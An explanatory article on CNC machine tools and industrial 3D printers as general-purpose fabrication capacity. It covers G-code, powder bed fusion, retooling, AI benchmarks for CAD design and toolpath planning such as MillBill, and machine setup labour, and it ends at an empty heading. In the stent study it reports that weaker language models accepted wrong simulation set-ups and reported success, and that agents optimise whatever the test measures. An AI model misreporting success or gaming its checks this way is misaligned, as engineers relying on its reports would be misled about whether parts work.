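# Networked CNC machine tools and industrial 3D printers as general-purpose fabrication capacity

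## How CNC machines and industrial 3D printers turn a file into a part

A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a mill, lathe or grinder, that shapes metal or another solid material. With computer numerical control (CNC), a computer moves the machine by executing a stored program. An industrial 3D printer also works from a stored program, but instead of cutting material away it adds material, usually layer by layer, which engineers call additive manufacturing. Together, these machines make parts for aircraft, cars, medical implants and many kinds of machinery, including more machine tools.

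CNC machines and industrial 3D printers come up in discussions of advanced AI because an AI system can act on the physical world only through machines or people, and these machines can make many different things. Most factory machinery does a narrow job, such as filling bottles. A CNC mill can make a bracket in the morning and a pump housing in the afternoon. The most visible difference between the two jobs is the file, but less visible differences determine how much someone can produce by controlling the file alone. The easiest way to find those differences is to follow one part from start to finish.

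### The cutting machines

In milling, a spinning cutter removes material from a part held in a vice or fixture. In turning, a lathe spins the part against a cutting edge, which suits shafts, bushes and other round parts. A laser, plasma torch or water jet cuts flat parts by following an outline across a sheet, and a press often bends the result into a box or bracket.

An axis is a direction in which the machine can move under program control. A three-axis mill moves left and right (X), forward and back (Y), and up and down (Z). Its cutter approaches the part from one side, so someone has to turn the part over to machine the other faces. A five-axis mill adds two rotations that tilt either the part or the cutter, so it can reach five sides of a block in one clamping.

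Many mills also change their own tools, and these are called machining centres. *Canonical Machining Commands*, from the US standards institute NIST, models such a machine with a carousel that stores the tools, a changer that swaps them, and a shuttle that exchanges pallets.

### Milling a bracket

An example part is an L-shaped aluminium bracket, 80 mm long. Its foot is 10 mm thick and has two holes 50 mm apart, each threaded for an M8 bolt (8 mm across).

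The bracket starts as a CAD (computer-aided design) model, a digital description of its geometry. No machine hits a dimension exactly, so the designer also states tolerances, the permitted deviations from the design. If the drawing gives the hole spacing as 50 mm plus or minus 0.1 mm, a bracket with holes 49.93 mm apart passes and one with holes 49.85 mm apart is scrap. Many CAD models show a threaded hole as a plain cylinder, with the thread specified in a note on the drawing, so the geometry file alone may not contain everything needed to make the part.

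Next, computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software turns the model into tool movements for a particular machine. Someone has to choose the starting block, the cutters, the order of cuts and the speeds, though software may be able to take over some of these choices. The CAM software then writes the program in G-code, the line-by-line language that most CNC machines execute.

LinuxCNC, a free program that runs machine tools from an ordinary computer, has a manual that sets out the grammar. A line consists of "words", each a letter followed by a number. In the line G1 X3, the first word commands a straight move at cutting speed and the second gives the destination, 3 on the X axis. Here are five lines that thread the bracket's first hole, after a drill has already made it:

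```
G21 G90 G54
T3 M6 G43
S500 M3
G0 X15 Y20 Z5
G33.1 Z-14 K1.25
```

- The first line sets the units to millimetres, makes all positions absolute, and selects the first stored coordinate system. For this job its zero point is a corner of the foot's finished upper face, a known distance below the top of the aluminium block.
- The second puts tool 3 in the spindle and corrects all later moves for that tool's length. Tool 3 is a tap, a hardened screw with cutting edges.
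- The third starts the spindle turning clockwise at 500 revolutions a minute.
- The fourth moves the tap at full speed to a point 5 mm above the hole.
- The last drives the tap down to 14 mm below the surface, advancing 1.25 mm with each turn to match the pitch of an M8 thread. The spindle then reverses and the tap winds itself back out.

According to LinuxCNC's documentation, the tap in that last line continues past the programmed depth until the spindle has stopped and reversed, so it needs clearance beneath the bracket.

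The first two lines also depend on physical facts that the file cannot establish. G54 is right only if somebody has located the block and stored its position. T3 is a tap only if somebody has put one in that slot, and G43 helps only if somebody has measured the tap. The controller signals an error if the spindle is not turning when threading starts or if the tool number is missing from its table. A missing hole is not among the errors listed for the threading command, and without a hole the tap will probably snap.

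A program written for one machine may not work on another. *The NIST RS274NGC Interpreter*, by Kramer, Proctor and Messina, describes software that reads one dialect of G-code and can drive machining centres with three to six axes, but other controllers use other dialects. Even within a single controller, such as LinuxCNC, the meaning of a line depends on the machine's mode. On a lathe set to diameter mode, X1 puts the cutter half an inch from the centre line, because the number is the diameter of the finished part.

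With the program loaded, an operator clamps a sawn block of aluminium in a vice and locates its corner. If the machine has a touch probe, a probe command moves it towards the block, stops it on contact and stores the coordinates. The mill then flattens the top, cuts away the inside of the L, and drills and taps two holes. On a three-axis machine, the operator now turns the part over, clamps it again, sets a new zero and mills off the metal the vice gripped the first time. Any mismatch between the two zeros directly changes the thickness of the foot.

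The controller can use up some of the tolerance before the metal bends or warms up. The command G64 lets it round off corners in the programmed path so it doesn't have to slow down for them. G64 P0.015 keeps the tool within 0.015 units of that path, but without a number, the controller prioritizes speed however far the tool strays.

The cutter leaves thin, sharp ridges called burrs along the edges, which a person removes with a hand tool or the machine removes in another pass. The last step is measuring the part. Calipers are enough for the outside, and a screw-in gauge shows whether the threads accept a bolt. The hole spacing needs a more careful measurement, perhaps with the same probe that located the block.

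### The printing processes

The standards body ASTM sorts 3D printing into seven families, which *A bibliometric method for assessing technological maturity* briefly defines. Someone ordering parts is most likely to encounter four of them.

The main industrial 3D printing process for metal is powder bed fusion. Barclift, Joshi and colleagues (2016) describe the cycle in *Cost Modeling and Depreciation for Reused Powder Feedstocks in Powder Bed Fusion*. The machine spreads a layer of powder, and a laser or electron beam melts one cross-section of the part into it. The bed then drops, a blade or roller spreads the next layer, and the cycle repeats until the part is complete. Metal versions usually run in inert gas or a vacuum, because metal powder reacts with air when it melts. Other versions fuse plastic powder. *Unlocking the future of precision manufacturing*, a review of printing with fibre-reinforced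 materials, lists expensive equipment, limited part size and unavoidable finishing work among the drawbacks.

Material extrusion is the simple, cheap process familiar from desktop printers. A nozzle lays down melted plastic. *Is Additive Manufacturing an Environmentally and Economically Preferred Alternative for Mass Production?* lists ABS (the plastic in toy bricks) and PLA (a plant-based plastic) as typical feedstocks.

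Resin printing, or vat photopolymerisation, hardens a liquid with ultraviolet light. It produces the finest detail of the four processes, down to thousandths of a millimetre according to *Establishing a Framework for Fused Filament Fabrication Process Optimization*, which adds that the process works only with curable resins and that its accuracy limits part volume. *Unlocking the future of precision manufacturing* gives a maximum of 2,100 by 700 by 800 mm for the process. The two accounts are probably compatible, since the largest machine need not be the most precise. Resin parts can be brittle.

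In binder jetting, a print head deposits liquid glue onto powder. The same review lists sizes up to 4,000 by 2,000 by 1,000 mm and recommends the process for high volumes. *Additive manufacturing of titanium-based alloys* describes it as fast and fairly cheap, but with poor accuracy and surface finish, and notes that the part needs another material soaked into its pores to have good mechanical properties. *Additive manufacturing in aerospace and defense*, from the engineering trade publication Machine Design, reports that money is going into developing metal binder jetting for aircraft parts whose failure would matter less.

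Resin printers and binder jets differ so much in accuracy that a single tolerance figure for "3D printing" would mean very little.

### Printing the same bracket

The metal bracket calls for powder bed fusion. *Cost Modelling for Powder Bed Fusion and Directed Energy Deposition Additive Manufacturing* lists seven stages for a metal print: preparation, build job preparation, machine setup, the build, removal, build plate removal and post-processing (everything done to the part afterwards). Only one of the seven is the printing. Against the milled bracket, these steps differ:

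- **Preparing the file.** Software slices the model into layers, and no cutter paths are necessary. Somebody chooses the angle at which the bracket stands on the build plate and adds supports, which anchor it and limit warping from the heat. Barclift and colleagues wrote in 2016 that software could automate this step but was not robust for metal, so shops fell back on the operator's experience and repeated attempts.
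- **Setting up.** There is no vice and there are no cutters. The operator loads aluminium powder, fills the chamber with gas and selects the laser settings, with some care, because fine metal powder can explode and is bad for the lungs.
- **Getting the part out.** Somebody clears away the loose powder and keeps it for the next job, then separates the bracket from the plate and cuts off the supports.
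- **Treating the metal.** Printing leaves stress in the part and sometimes pores. Heat treatment relieves the stress, and hot isostatic pressing (heat plus high gas pressure from all sides) closes pores.
- **Making the threads.** A printed M8 thread comes out rough. The usual answer is to print the holes undersize, then drill and tap them, which puts the bracket in a vice on a machine tool after all.
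- **Checking it.** Calipers and gauges still do their job, but they can't find a pore. If the laser heats the powder too briefly it may not fuse properly, and the weak spot can become a crack, as SiliconANGLE's *Freeform reels in $67M for its 3D metal printing system* (2026) explains. Demanding parts may need an X-ray scan.

Unlike a block of aluminium, the powder ages as it is reused, so the same file on the same printer can give slightly different metal a few months later. Barclift and colleagues review several tests of this on titanium alloy. In one, Tang and co-workers ran the same powder through 21 builds in an electron-beam printer. Its oxygen content rose from 0.08 to 0.19 per cent by weight, and the parts' tensile strength rose from 920 to 1,039 megapascals. Tang's group advised reusing powder no more than four times to keep the metal within its specification. Grainger put another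 batch through 38 builds on a laser machine, found no significant change in tensile properties, and saw no need to discard the powder, but warned against applying the result to other machines. The two results are hard to reconcile without knowing more about how each machine handles powder.

Printing the bracket would also make little sense. Machine Design calls sending a conventionally designed part straight to a printer the most persistent misuse of the technology in aerospace, because the part keeps the compromises made for cutting and doesn't use the freedom that printing allows. A designer who planned to print the bracket would start with the loads on it and would probably choose a shape other than an L.

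### Reprogramming and retooling

The word "reprogrammable", which people use for all these machines, has a narrower meaning than it seems to. The clearest definition comes from robotics. *Robots and robotic devices* (2012), a vocabulary from the international standards organisation ISO, defines a machine as reprogrammable if its programmed motions "can be changed without physical alteration" of the mechanical system. It separately defines a multipurpose machine as one that can take on a different application *with* physical alteration. ISO has since withdrawn that edition. Müller (2025) keeps using the old meanings in *World Robotics 2025*, the industry's statistical yearbook, while noting that the 2021 edition defines neither word.

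The definition is easy to satisfy because it leaves out the tooling. IEEE's overview *Industrial robots* excludes the tool on the end of the arm and the fixtures that hold the work, so a welding robot counts as reprogrammable even if a new product means rebuilding everything around it. The same is true of a mill. Reprogramming it means loading a new program, which takes seconds. The rest of the changeover is retooling, which can involve different cutters, workholding and material, and a different plan for measuring the result. Retooling can take anywhere from almost no time to days, depending on the job.

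The bracket shows how uneven this is:

| Change to the bracket | On the mill | On the metal printer |
|---|---|---|
| Holes 55 mm apart instead of 50 | New program, and a new figure on the inspection sheet | New build file, and a new program for the tapping |
| M6 threads instead of M8 | New program, drill, tap and thread gauge | New build file; the drill, tap and gauge change here too |
| A round flange instead of an L | New program and a new way to clamp it, perhaps with purpose-made jaws | New build file and supports; no new fixture until finishing |
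| Titanium instead of aluminium | New stock, cutters and speeds | Empty the powder, clean the chamber, change the filters, refill, and use new laser settings and heat treatment |

Printers have the advantage when the shape of the part changes, and companies that sell printed parts emphasize this. SiliconANGLE's report on Freeform, a start-up that runs its own metal printers and sells the parts they make, contrasts the quick reconfiguration of a printer with the "months" spent setting up a CNC production line for a handful of parts. That is a fair description of a production line, but a small machine shop making five brackets would need only a vice, a few standard cutters and the program.

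The printer can also make unrelated parts at the same time, which the mill mostly can't. Barclift and colleagues cite a case in which Rickenbacher and co-workers printed three different shapes from the same powder in one build, for 41 per cent less than the cost of printing them separately.

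## Designing a part and writing its machine program

The bracket's design, cutting plan and G-code were all created on a computer before the mill moved, so an AI system can work on them without handling anything physical. In 2026 several research groups measured how much of this work AI can do. Some results are strong, but nearly all come from simulated machining.

### Designing the part

A designer has to find a set of parts that will perform the required functions. A clamp, for example, must close, hold an object and let go. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run software and revise their work, can do this job. Its benchmark, FunCADBench, has 46 mechanisms, from kitchen tongs and scissors to a coin sorter and an alarm clock. The agent builds each mechanism in CAD, and a physics simulator then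 operates it. A design passes only if it performs every function in the request and its parts don't overlap as they move.

With one attempt and three hours for each mechanism, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 32 of the 46, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 22, xAI's Grok 4.6 solved 19 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 14. Fable solved 27 of the 31 mechanisms that the benchmark classes as low or medium complexity, but only 5 of the 15 complex ones. The other three models solved only one complex mechanism between them. No model produced a working hinged toolbox, even though it has the lowest difficulty grade on all five of the benchmark's scales. Grok solved 36 mechanisms, up from 19, when it had up to eight attempts at each and could read the records of its earlier attempts.

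The scores depend heavily on the testing available to the model. Astra solved 1 mechanism with only the written requirements, 8 with a simulator as well, and 22 when the researchers' software tested every required function on each draft and reported what had failed. When Astra chose its own tests for an alarm clock, it simulated the timekeeping for ten minutes and the striker separately, but never ran the sequence of setting, triggering and stopping the alarm. In the finished clock, the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever.

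Fable used the feedback to improve its gripper. The gripper closed on an object once, but the object tipped over when released, so the second grip closed on nothing and recorded 0 newtons. Fable then widened the pads and the support under the object, and the second grip reached 14.4 newtons, above the required 10.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that friction, loose tolerances and slight misalignment can jam a mechanism that runs smoothly in a simulator. They 3D-printed and assembled some of the designs, including a two-digit counter and a gravity timer, and filmed them working. That is encouraging, but they chose which designs to print, so there is no success rate for printed designs to compare with the 32 out of 46.

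Progress here has been fast. In *Agent-Aided Design for Dynamic CAD Models*, a May 2026 conference paper, Adler, Russo and Cafarella (2026) wrote that no existing system could design a working pair of scissors. Their own system, AADvark, did it from two photographs in 20 rounds of revision, which took about four hours and cost $15.85. Most of the rounds went on the finger holes, probably because AADvark can build parts only from rectangular blocks. The only moving joint it supports is a hinge. Some of the difficulty came from using software designed for people. The assembly solver sometimes returned a part facing the wrong way, which a human user can fix with a button, but this caused problems for the agent until the researchers changed the solver.

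AI agents can also improve a part that already exists. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, gave GPT-6 Astra the CAD model of a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that a balloon expands inside a blood vessel to hold it open. Expanding the stent bends its zigzag struts at 60 points called crowns, where the metal is most likely to fail. Astra could change about 1,650 values in the CAD model and run up to 15 simulations, each of which took about two hours. Its best design lowered the main measure of strain in the crowns by 32 per cent, for $19 in language-model charges. Tosca, an industrial optimisation program with the same simulation limit, improved the original design by about a tenth and then stopped making progress.

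The task was less intricate than the figure of 1,650 suggests, because Astra mostly gave whole families of crowns the same shape, and 27 to 40 values are enough to describe a typical design. The researchers also checked an earlier Astra design, with a 25 per cent improvement, in a more detailed model that includes crimping and damage to the metal. Its crowns were 14 per cent less strained than the original's, and its worst spot had 63 per cent less damage. But it needed about 16 per cent more force to crimp, and slightly more of its metal passed the damage threshold. An engineer would have to decide whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

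People still wrote the stent's simulation set-up, because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success. The alarm clock failed in a similar way. An agent can work through drafts quickly, but it improves whatever the test measures. In both projects, people designed the tests that worked.

A design that passes every functional test can still be hard to make. A design for manufacturability (DFM) check asks whether a given process can make a design at acceptable cost and quality. *AgentsCAD* (George, 2026) describes a group of agents that run this check for plastic 3D printing and then correct the design. On a birdhouse, the agents found the overhangs, where the plastic would have nothing beneath to support it, and proposed workable corrections. A single birdhouse is weak evidence, and George claims only a partial solution to the problem of describing geometry to a language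 model.

### Planning the cuts

Process planning is the job of deciding how to make a part. Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues describe it in *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* as an immense burden on the people who do it, since they have to choose tools, speeds and routes that all affect one another. Researchers have tried to automate process planning for decades, but in practice it still relies on human experts.

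*MillBill* (2026), by researchers at Lomonosov Moscow State University, Innopolis University and two other laboratories, describes a system that handles every step from CAD model to machine program for three-axis mills. The user supplies a CAD model, a block of material and the name of the material. MillBill returns one G-code program for each setup (each clamping of the part).

The system splits the work between a language model and conventional geometric software. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, makes choices that require shop knowledge, such as which cutter to use and how deep to cut. It is a mid-sized open model that a company can run on its own computers, so the designs need not leave the building. The geometric software does everything that needs exact numbers, including writing all the coordinates and G-code.

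The software starts by recognising features such as holes, pockets, slots and steps. A CAD file usually describes a solid by its faces and the edges where they meet, a format called boundary representation, or B-rep. A neural network labels each face with a feature type, and the software then measures the feature's size from the geometry. On the bracket, it should find two cylinders 6.8 mm across, the usual drill size for an M8 thread.

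The threads may appear only in a note on the drawing. Khana, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-Aware Mapping of 2D Drawing Annotations to 3D CAD Features* that 2D drawings are still the main carrier of such information in the car and aerospace industries, although a CAD file can hold it too. MillBill therefore has to match each drawing note to a feature, which it does by scoring every possible pairing. The right type of feature adds 0.35 to the score, matching dimensions add 0.5, and a matching location adds 0.15. A note specifying M8 threads would score at least 0.85 against the bracket's two holes. The software accepts a thread match at 0.75 or above without using the language model.

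Next comes the choice of setups. A region that is visible from one side may still be out of reach, because a cutter has a limited length and sits in a holder much wider than itself. MillBill uses a reach test to rule such regions out. For a point at height z, the software finds H, the greatest height of the finished part within a distance ρ of that point, where ρ is the holder's radius minus the cutter's radius. If the cutter sticks out of its holder by a length L, it can reach the point only if:

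H − z ≤ L

Suppose a cutter 10 mm across sticks out 45 mm from a holder 40 mm across, so ρ is 15 mm. If the bracket's upright rises 60 mm above the foot, the corner between them fails the test from above because the holder hits the upright before the cutter reaches the foot. If the foot projects 40 mm, the same corner passes from the front, with the bracket lying on its back.

MillBill chooses from six directions, starting with the one that reaches the most material and then adding whichever reaches the most of what is left, until the gain is negligible. Its test for reach doesn't check the whole holder at every position, so it can accept a region where the holder would collide. For holes, the software checks only visibility and assumes the drill is long enough.

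For each setup the software drafts a standard plan, which the language model then edits. The usual order is reference faces, rough cuts, finishing cuts, holes and deburring. The model can change the order, but the software moves any step that breaks a fixed rule, such as the rule that roughing comes before finishing. *CNCGEN* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why order matters. If two pockets overlap, cutting either one changes how much metal is left in the other, so the right toolpath for a pocket depends on what the machine has already cut.

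The software also shortlists cutters from a library of 75. It drops those that are too wide, too short or unsuitable for the material, and ranks the largest remaining cutter highest. The language model may pick any other cutter in the library.

Spindle speed comes from a formula. If the cutting edge should move through the metal at v metres a minute and the cutter is D millimetres across, the spindle should make n turns a minute:

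n = 1000 v / (π D)

At a cutting speed of 300 metres a minute, which is reasonable for aluminium, a 10 mm cutter should turn at about 9,550 revolutions a minute. A 6 mm cutter would need about 15,900, but the machine in MillBill's tests has a maximum speed of 12,000, so the software would cap it there. The software also estimates the power each cut needs and makes the cut shallower if the spindle can't supply it.

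MillBill then generates the toolpaths. It uses FreeCAD, a free design program, to produce some of them and to write the final G-code. MillBill's own code computes the rest and lifts the cutter wherever a move would cut into the finished part. Commercial CAM software makes similar geometric calculations. Autodesk's documentation for Fusion, for example, describes a "rest machining" function that restricts a toolpath to material that earlier tools left behind.

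Finally, the software simulates the cutting and compares the result with the design. It corrects simple errors and passes the others to the language model, which can choose from a short list of fixes, such as another cutter or a different depth of cut. MillBill makes up to three attempts at each setup and keeps the best. A part takes 16 minutes on average, including less than two minutes of planning by the language model.

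### MillBill's results on 100 parts

*MillBill* measures accuracy as the share of a part's surface that ends up within a given tolerance of the design. The software spreads 600,000 points over the surface of the intended part. From each point, it checks for metal at four distances outwards and four inwards, the furthest equal to the tolerance. A spot has excess material if there is metal at all four outward distances, and the cutter has gouged it if metal is missing at all four inward ones. The rest of the surface counts as within tolerance.

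The 100 test parts come from GrabCAD, an online library of user-shared CAD models, and range from 5 mm to 1.84 metres long. The researchers selected parts that a three-axis mill can reach almost completely from the six directions, so the test barely covers awkward shapes. Ninety of the parts needed more than one setup.

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 do the whole job by writing and running their own geometry code. Each had a budget of $2 and up to 80 turns per part, and received no feedback on its programs. The table gives the results at a tolerance of 0.1 mm:

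| System | Surface within tolerance | Gouged | Excess material |
|---|---|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.54% | 2.1% |
| MillBill without a language model | 97.0% | 0.77% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.50% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.76% | 12.3% |
| MillBill, cutting from above only | 66.4% | 0.58% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% | 38.99% | 53.5% |
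| The uncut block | 9.3% | 0% | 90.7% |

The averages leave out one part for Astra and 18 for Qwen on which scoring failed or the G-code was invalid.

Nearly all of the system's accuracy comes from geometric software, and the language model, Qwen, contributes very little. Without Qwen, MillBill's standard plan gets 97.0 per cent of the surface within tolerance. Adding it improves 43 parts and makes 23 worse, for an average gain of about a third of a percentage point. When Qwen has to write its own geometry code, its parts end up worse than the blocks they started from. Restricting MillBill to one direction, by contrast, lowers its accuracy by 31 points. MillBill's developers have published the code, so other AI systems could use it too.

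*MillBill* correctly reports that a modest open model beat the best commercial ones in the researchers' tests, but the conditions favoured MillBill, which could revise its work in response to the simulator. With only one attempt, it reaches 95.6 per cent, not far above Astra's 94.3. The researchers did not give Astra or Opus the geometric software, and a budget of more than $2 might also have helped them.

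Astra also gets slightly more of the surface within a tolerance of 0.05 mm, 90.2 per cent against MillBill's 89.3. MillBill computes many of its toolpaths on a grid with cells at least 0.1 mm wide, which may explain why its results worsen at finer tolerances.

### Why 97 per cent of the surface is not a 97 per cent pass rate

An inspector can reject a part even when most of it is right. If the bracket is 80 mm long and 50 mm high, with a foot 50 mm deep and metal 10 mm thick, the walls of its two holes make up about 2.4 per cent of its surface. If the program left out both holes, nobody could bolt the bracket to anything, yet 97.6 per cent of the surface would still be within tolerance, which is higher than MillBill's average.

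The results for individual parts look very different from the averages. The Astra agent got 100.0 per cent of the surface within tolerance on 29 of the 100 parts, the Opus agent on 14 and MillBill on one (rounded to one decimal place). But Astra also fell below 90 per cent on 18 parts, including one at 1.1 per cent, while MillBill fell below 90 per cent on 5.

Astra's programs were often perfect but sometimes badly wrong, while MillBill's were nearly always close. The agents that wrote their own code mainly made mistakes in converting coordinates for a part lying on its side and in allowing for the size of the tool. Such a mistake can spoil a whole face of the part, and if the tool gouges the part, the metal can't be put back. MillBill's errors were mostly small areas of leftover metal, which a further pass can often remove.

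Some of MillBill's near misses would probably pass a real inspection, because a little extra metal in an inside corner may not matter if no other part has to fit there. But a part with a perfect score could still fail, because the measure applies the same tolerance to the whole surface, and a bearing seat may need to be accurate to about a hundredth of a millimetre. The simulation also doesn't check threads.

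### Planners that stop earlier

Many AI planners don't produce toolpaths. *Design-to-Plan* (2026), by the same group as Khana and colleagues, coordinates several language-model agents that plan from both the 3D model and the 2D drawing. MillBill's three planning stages follow its structure, but according to *MillBill*, Design-to-Plan stops before toolpaths, so it doesn't check its plans by cutting a part, even in simulation.

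An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that this is a serious gap, because a list of operations can look correct and still lead to the wrong part. They trained their system, CNCGEN, on about 50,000 synthetic examples to produce operations and toolpaths. When they withheld information about earlier cuts from its toolpath generator, the system listed the operations almost as accurately as before but was much less accurate at removing the right metal.

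CNCGEN's tests are too coarse to show whether its parts would pass. They include 800 held-out records of real machining jobs, which is a better check than using synthetic parts alone. But the simulator divides space into cells 4 mm wide, while the tolerance on the bracket's hole spacing is 0.1 mm.

### What the simulations leave out

MillBill and CNCGEN were both tested in simulation. According to *MillBill*, the system does not model clamping, check for collisions with fixtures, or account for vibration, tool wear or the bending of the cutter. It also does not check that the part fits in the machine, and it averaged 98.8 per cent on six test parts that were too long for a typical three-axis machining centre.

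Bending alone can use up most of a tolerance of 0.1 mm. A cutter held at one end behaves roughly like a diving board, and a sideways force F bends it by:

δ = F L³ / (3 E I)

L is again the length that sticks out, E is the stiffness of the cutter's material and I depends on the cutter's thickness. If a solid carbide rod 6 mm across sticks out 45 mm, a force of 100 newtons deflects it by about 0.08 mm. Halving the length would cut the deflection to 0.01 mm. MillBill chooses gentler cuts for long tools, which should help, but its simulation doesn't include bending of the cutter.

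Precision shops correct for such effects by measuring parts and adjusting the program. Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026) write in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human–AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* that complex aerospace parts need limited corrections based on inspection, simulation and knowledge of the process. They consider off-the-shelf language-model assistants too unreliable to handle this alone, and describe their own system as an aid to human decisions.

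Software can do more to prevent collisions. In *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, Lee (2026) proposes requiring a mathematical proof that a language model's program is safe from collisions before a machine runs it. The method divides the space inside the machine into small cells and labels each one as tool, stock, environment (which includes the clamps) or empty. It then adapts a rule from separation logic, which computer scientists use to prove that two parts of a program don't interfere with the same memory. Under the adapted rule, the tool and a clamp may never occupy the same cell.

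For each move in the G-code, a checker computes which cells the tool would pass through, with a margin for physical uncertainty. If any of those cells belongs to a clamp, the proof fails. The checker then reports the line number and a box around the collision, and the language model generates another route. This repeats until the checker has proved every move safe.

A conventional simulation can miss a collision that falls between the positions it samples. A proof that covers the whole swept path would rule out such collisions. But a collision-free program can still cut the wrong shape, so a shop would also need to compare the result with the design, as MillBill does. The proof also holds only if the clamps match the computer model. If someone has fixed a clamp 20 mm from its modeled position, the machine can still drive the cutter into it.

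## Setting up the machine and keeping it running

Setup is the work of preparing a machine for a job, including putting the clamps, the block and the cutters in the positions the program requires. In most machine shops, people still do most of this work. Setup takes about as long for one part as for a hundred, so it accounts for much of the cost of using one mill for many different products.

### From a finished program to a good bracket

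Open Oregon's *CNC Operation*, a textbook unit for student machinists, lists steps for operating a mill in which a person does nearly everything except the cutting.

To make the bracket, someone first fetches a bar of the right aluminium alloy and saws off a block a few millimetres larger than the finished part. A lathe with a bar feeder can skip much of this work, because the feeder pushes a long bar through the spindle so that the lathe can cut off one finished part and start the next. A cheaper device called a bar puller sits among the lathe's tools, grips the end of the bar and draws it out, according to the trade magazine Modern Machine Shop's *Best Practices of Top U.S. Shops* (2015).

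A vice, chuck or fixture then holds the block still, which is called workholding. A loose block can slide along three axes and rotate about each of them. Machinists usually prevent all six movements with six points of contact: three under the block, two along one side and one at the end. A clamp pushes the block against these points, and each new block that touches all six sits in the same place as the last one. An ordinary vice with a stop at one end is enough for a rectangular block. Machinists often hold odd shapes in soft aluminium jaws, which they cut on the same mill to match the part's outline.

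Someone also has to decide how tightly the vice should grip the part. If each jaw presses with a force N and the coefficient of friction is μ, the two jaws can resist a sideways force of up to 2μN. If N is 10,000 newtons and μ is 0.2, the vice can resist 4,000 newtons, which is ample for the bracket. The same force would bend a thin-walled part, which would spring into a different shape when the vice opened. MillBill doesn't model clamping, so a person would have to make these choices for its programs too.

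Next, a person fits each cutter into a holder and puts the holder in the carousel slot specified in the program. The controller also needs a measurement of how far each cutter sticks out. To measure this by hand, the operator lowers the cutter until its tip just touches the top of the block and then stores the position. A touch setter, a sensor inside the machine, can do this automatically. CNCCookbook, a website for machinists, warns that a completely wrong length can cause a collision that damages the tool and probably the machine or the workholding. Some shops measure their cutters on a separate instrument called a presetter, so the mill can keep working on the previous job.

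The operator now has to find the part's zero point. Working by hand, they square the vice to the machine's axes and locate the edges of the workpiece. CIMCO, a CNC software company, describes setting the height with a dial indicator, which shows tiny movements, and a precise one-by-two-by-three-inch steel block. A touch probe in the spindle can replace most of this work if the workpiece is roughly in the expected position.

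Then the operator loads the program and tests it. Open Oregon recommends a dry run about two inches above the part, which should reveal a badly wrong zero or a move in the wrong direction. For the first real cut, the operator usually slows the machine down and stays close enough to stop it.

The first bracket may still be the wrong size. For example, it might be 80.08 mm long instead of 80 mm because the cutter bent away from the metal by 0.04 mm at each end. Many programs keep the cutter's centre one radius away from the part, using a radius stored in the controller. If the operator lowers the stored radius by 0.04 mm, the cutter moves in by that amount at both ends, and the next bracket should be close to 80 mm. With a probe and some extra code, the machine can make this correction without the operator.

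On a three-axis mill, the operator then turns the bracket over, first cleaning the jaws because a metal chip 0.1 mm thick trapped under the part can tilt it enough to ruin it. The second side needs a new zero, its own cautious first run and its own corrections. A five-axis mill avoids much of this repetition. Modern Machine Shop points out that even fairly simple parts can benefit, because the machine can turn the part to an angle, lock it there and cut as a three-axis mill would.

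### Preparing a powder-bed printer

Someone also has to get a powder-bed printer ready and empty it afterwards. The work typically divides up like this:

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Sieve the reused powder and load it | A person, or a closed sieving and conveying system in larger plants |
| Fit the build plate and level it | A person |
| Check the blade that spreads the powder, and clean the window that the laser shines through | A person |
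| Fill the chamber with inert gas and heat the plate | The printer |
| Check that the first layers spread evenly | A person, often with help from a camera |
| Remove the loose powder from the finished parts | A person with a brush and vacuum, or a machine that rotates and vibrates the plate |

Once the first layers look right, the printer can often run for many hours, and sometimes for days, without anyone loading anything, so it is easier to leave running overnight than a mill. But a part that curls upwards can catch the blade and spoil the whole build.

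### Setup time and batch size

Let S be the setup time, n the number of identical parts in the batch, and c the cycle time, which is the time each part takes once the job is running, including loading. The average time per part is:

t = S / n + c

If setup takes 60 minutes and each cycle takes 10, the results are:

| Parts in the batch | Setup time per part | Total time per part | Share of the time spent in cycles |
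|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 min | 70 min | 14% |
| 10 | 6 min | 16 min | 63% |
| 100 | 0.6 min | 10.6 min | 94% |

In a ten-hour day, this mill could make 8 different parts or 54 identical ones. The 8 different parts would need someone at the machine for eight of the ten hours, while the 54 identical ones would need an hour of setup plus the time to load each block. The mill can switch products at any time, but each switch takes another hour of a skilled person's work, so making a wider variety of parts requires more labour.

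Most shops respond by making parts in batches. A benchmarking report from Gardner Business Media (2025), which publishes Modern Machine Shop, separates the highest-scoring fifth of surveyed shops, called Top Shops, from the rest. The median batch is 50 parts in one group and 100 in the other.

The setup time S also depends on how much a job has in common with the one before it. Moving the bracket's holes 5 mm further apart takes little more than a new program, so setup might take 5 minutes instead of 60, and a single part 15 minutes instead of 70. A factory that designs its products as a family can therefore make many variants without much labour. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026) describes a Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, that makes 1,500 variants of machine controllers. The factory produces around 20 times as much as it did in 1989 with about the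 same number of workers. Those variants probably share most of their components and production steps, unlike the orders an ordinary machine shop receives.

Another way to save machine time is to do the setup away from the machine. On a mill with two pallets (removable tables), a person can clamp the next job on one while the machine cuts the job on the other, so the machine stops only to swap them. Setup still takes an hour of the person's time, so a shop that makes one-off parts this way gets more from its machines but needs nearly as many people.

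Printers avoid part of the problem because the n parts made in one setup can have different shapes, as long as they all use the same material and fit on the plate together. The build by Rickenbacher and co-workers, for example, combined three shapes.

### How much of the day machines spend cutting

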